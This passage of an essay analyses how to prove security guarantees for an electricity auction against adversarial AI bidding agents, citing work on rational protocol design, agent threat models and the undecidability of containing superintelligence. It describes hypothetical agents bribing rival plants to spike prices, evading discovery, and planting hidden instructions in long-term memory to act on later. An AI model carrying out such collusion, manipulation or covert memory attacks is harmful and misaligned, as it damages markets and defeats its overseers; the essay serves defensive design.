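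The last change would be easy to overlook because it could look like an ordinary business decision. Some dams buy electricity to pump water back uphill, and the operator might let their agents buy it without realising that this affects the guarantee.

### Attackers with costs and gains

Since the agents would need money to bribe a second plant's staff, the operator could try to make the attack unprofitable. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz, Maurer, Tackmann and Zikas, 2013) provides a method for this. It describes security as a game in which the designer chooses a protocol and the attacker, knowing the protocol, chooses an attack. The attacker gains a stated amount for each kind of breach and pays a stated cost for each participant it corrupts. The protocol is good enough if the best attack earns no more than the attacker could get from an ideal system, though attacks may still be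 possible.

Suppose the agents bribe two rival plants to withhold their electricity from the auction for four hours. The remaining rivals can supply 9,000 MW, so the operator needs 1,000 MW from the dams and has to pay up to €4,000 per MWh for it. At that price, the dams can earn €4 million an hour, compared with the €180,000 they would normally earn by selling all 3,000 MW at €60. The gain over four hours would be about €15.3 million, or €11.3 million after two bribes of €2 million each.

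Now suppose the dams' owners have to leave a deposit of €20 million, which they lose if the operator discovers the attack. If the operator discovers such attacks 80 percent of the time, the average result is

€15.3 million − €4 million − 0.8 × €20 million = −€4.7 million.

The attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds about 56 percent.

Some problems that can't be solved against a worst-case attacker can be solved if the attacker is assumed to be rational. *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues) studies how machines can reach agreement when an adversary controls some of them. No protocol can tolerate a worst-case adversary that corrupts half the machines or more, but the paper shows that this is possible for some adversaries with known preferences. *But Why Does It Work?* (Badertscher, Garay and colleagues) applies rational protocol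 design to Bitcoin. Earlier work had found Bitcoin secure only if honest participants hold most of its computing power, and the paper examines how far participants' financial incentives can replace that assumption.

The deposit is hard to set for an AI adversary because the designer has to know what the adversary would gain. An agent with a contract that pays out when electricity prices rise might earn €50 million from the same attack, and the deposit would no longer deter it. An agent that wants to cause a blackout may not care about the deposit at all. A more capable agent may also be better at avoiding discovery. The deposit is a sensible way to give the dams' human owners a reason to supervise their agents, but it doesn't justify removing the limit on rival plants from the guarantee.

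### What other threat models leave out

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and describes an adversary by its position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position is where the adversary stands, for example outside the system or among its legitimate users. Knowledge ranges from seeing only inputs and outputs to having full access to the model. The goal is to steal data, change the agent's behaviour or disrupt the agent. Persistence distinguishes a single interaction from a long campaign. Chu notes that most earlier surveys described adversaries only by their goals.

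Under this scheme, the bidding agents are legitimate users with partial knowledge who run a long campaign to change the auction's results. The description stays the same if AI-run capacity rises from 3,000 to 3,600 MW or if the computer accepts 40,000 wrong tags a day, even though either change breaks the guarantee. The scheme doesn't include compute, the number of attempts or the number of copies, so it can't be used to calculate a probability of success.

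It is still useful for finding attacks that a list of resources might miss. Chu describes attacks in which an agent stores a hidden instruction in its long-term memory and acts on it weeks later. No single session contains evidence of both events, so a defence that examines one session at a time can't detect the whole attack.

Some papers set numerical limits on the attacker. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, allows the attacker one planted instruction per task and tests every defence on the same tasks. This makes comparisons between defences fair, but the tests exclude attackers that adapt over several turns.

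### Can anyone prove a limit on a superior mind?

One objection is that no bound is credible when the adversary is more intelligent than the people who set it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) formalize this objection in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, starting from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops.

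Suppose a perfect harm checker could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when T stops, so the harm checker could be used to decide whether T stops. No program can do this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let such a machine act.

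The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but not a proof about one particular program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected such restrictions, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs to be general, but they allow for approximate methods with a small error rate.

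In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes part of the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, who treat containment as a question about a program's output. A program can also leak a secret by briefly writing it into memory and then erasing it. Containment therefore depends on how a program works as well as on its output, and Rice's theorem, the general theorem they rely on, doesn't cover such properties. Fox concludes that the question is still open, though he expects containment to turn out undecidable too.

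The auction's designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the guarantee depends on the auction computer, a specific and fairly simple system, and not on predicting the agents. The limit of 14,600 in 100 million holds for every program that could send the forged messages, including programs that nobody can analyse.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which a model is forced to stop after a fixed number of steps and a separate program, called a judge, replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. The combined system provably produces only outputs that the judge accepts, even if nobody understands how the model works. A judge that rejects any offer above €4,000 is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one that rejects everything harmful to humanity. Proofs about bounded systems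 are therefore far more useful against specific harms than against harm in general.

A more recent version of the objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked, although the check may take impossibly long. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next changes itself. He also shows that any checker limited to a set of behaviours can be fooled by a system that behaves well only within that set.

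This is a good reason not to base a guarantee on tests of the agents. But the auction's guarantee already covers every message the agents could send, so it holds however often they rewrite themselves. The argument becomes a serious problem if the operator lets an AI rewrite the auction computer's software, because the old proof does not cover the new version. The operator then has to hold back each update until somebody has proved it correct.

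A superhuman adversary might still defeat the guarantee by finding an attack that the specification leaves out, such as reading the secret bits from the hardware's electrical noise. This danger comes from an incomplete description of the system, not from undecidability.

### Do generous bounds make every system fail?

The opposite objection is that no system will pass if its designer assumes the worst about everything. This is true if every resource is unlimited.

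The remedy is to treat a resource as unlimited only when the designer can neither measure it nor enforce a limit on it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) does this for attackers who copy a commercial model by training their own model on its answers. It limits the number of queries and different prompts, but treats computation on the attacker's machines as unlimited, because the company controls only access to its model. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes a similar choice about knowledge in a study of AI agents that operate a computer. Its attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the agent's plan, but can't interfere with the planning model. A defence that works against this attacker also works against one that knows less.

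Generous assumptions about the adversary cost money. If the designer treats all the AI agents as one adversary, the auction needs enough capacity to replace all 3,000 MW. If the designer had good evidence that no more than half of them would ever act together, the market could manage with 1,500 MW less. At a hypothetical €40,000 per megawatt a year, the extra capacity costs €60 million a year, about as much as buyers would overpay in an hour and a half at €4,000. The operator can weigh that against the cost and reliability of the evidence.

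Some systems will fail even with carefully chosen bounds. If the auction computer ran ordinary, unverified software, its protection would depend on the agents being unable to find a flaw, which the designer cannot measure or enforce. The guarantee would then fail for a specific reason, and the operator could fix the problem by replacing the software that receives the messages.
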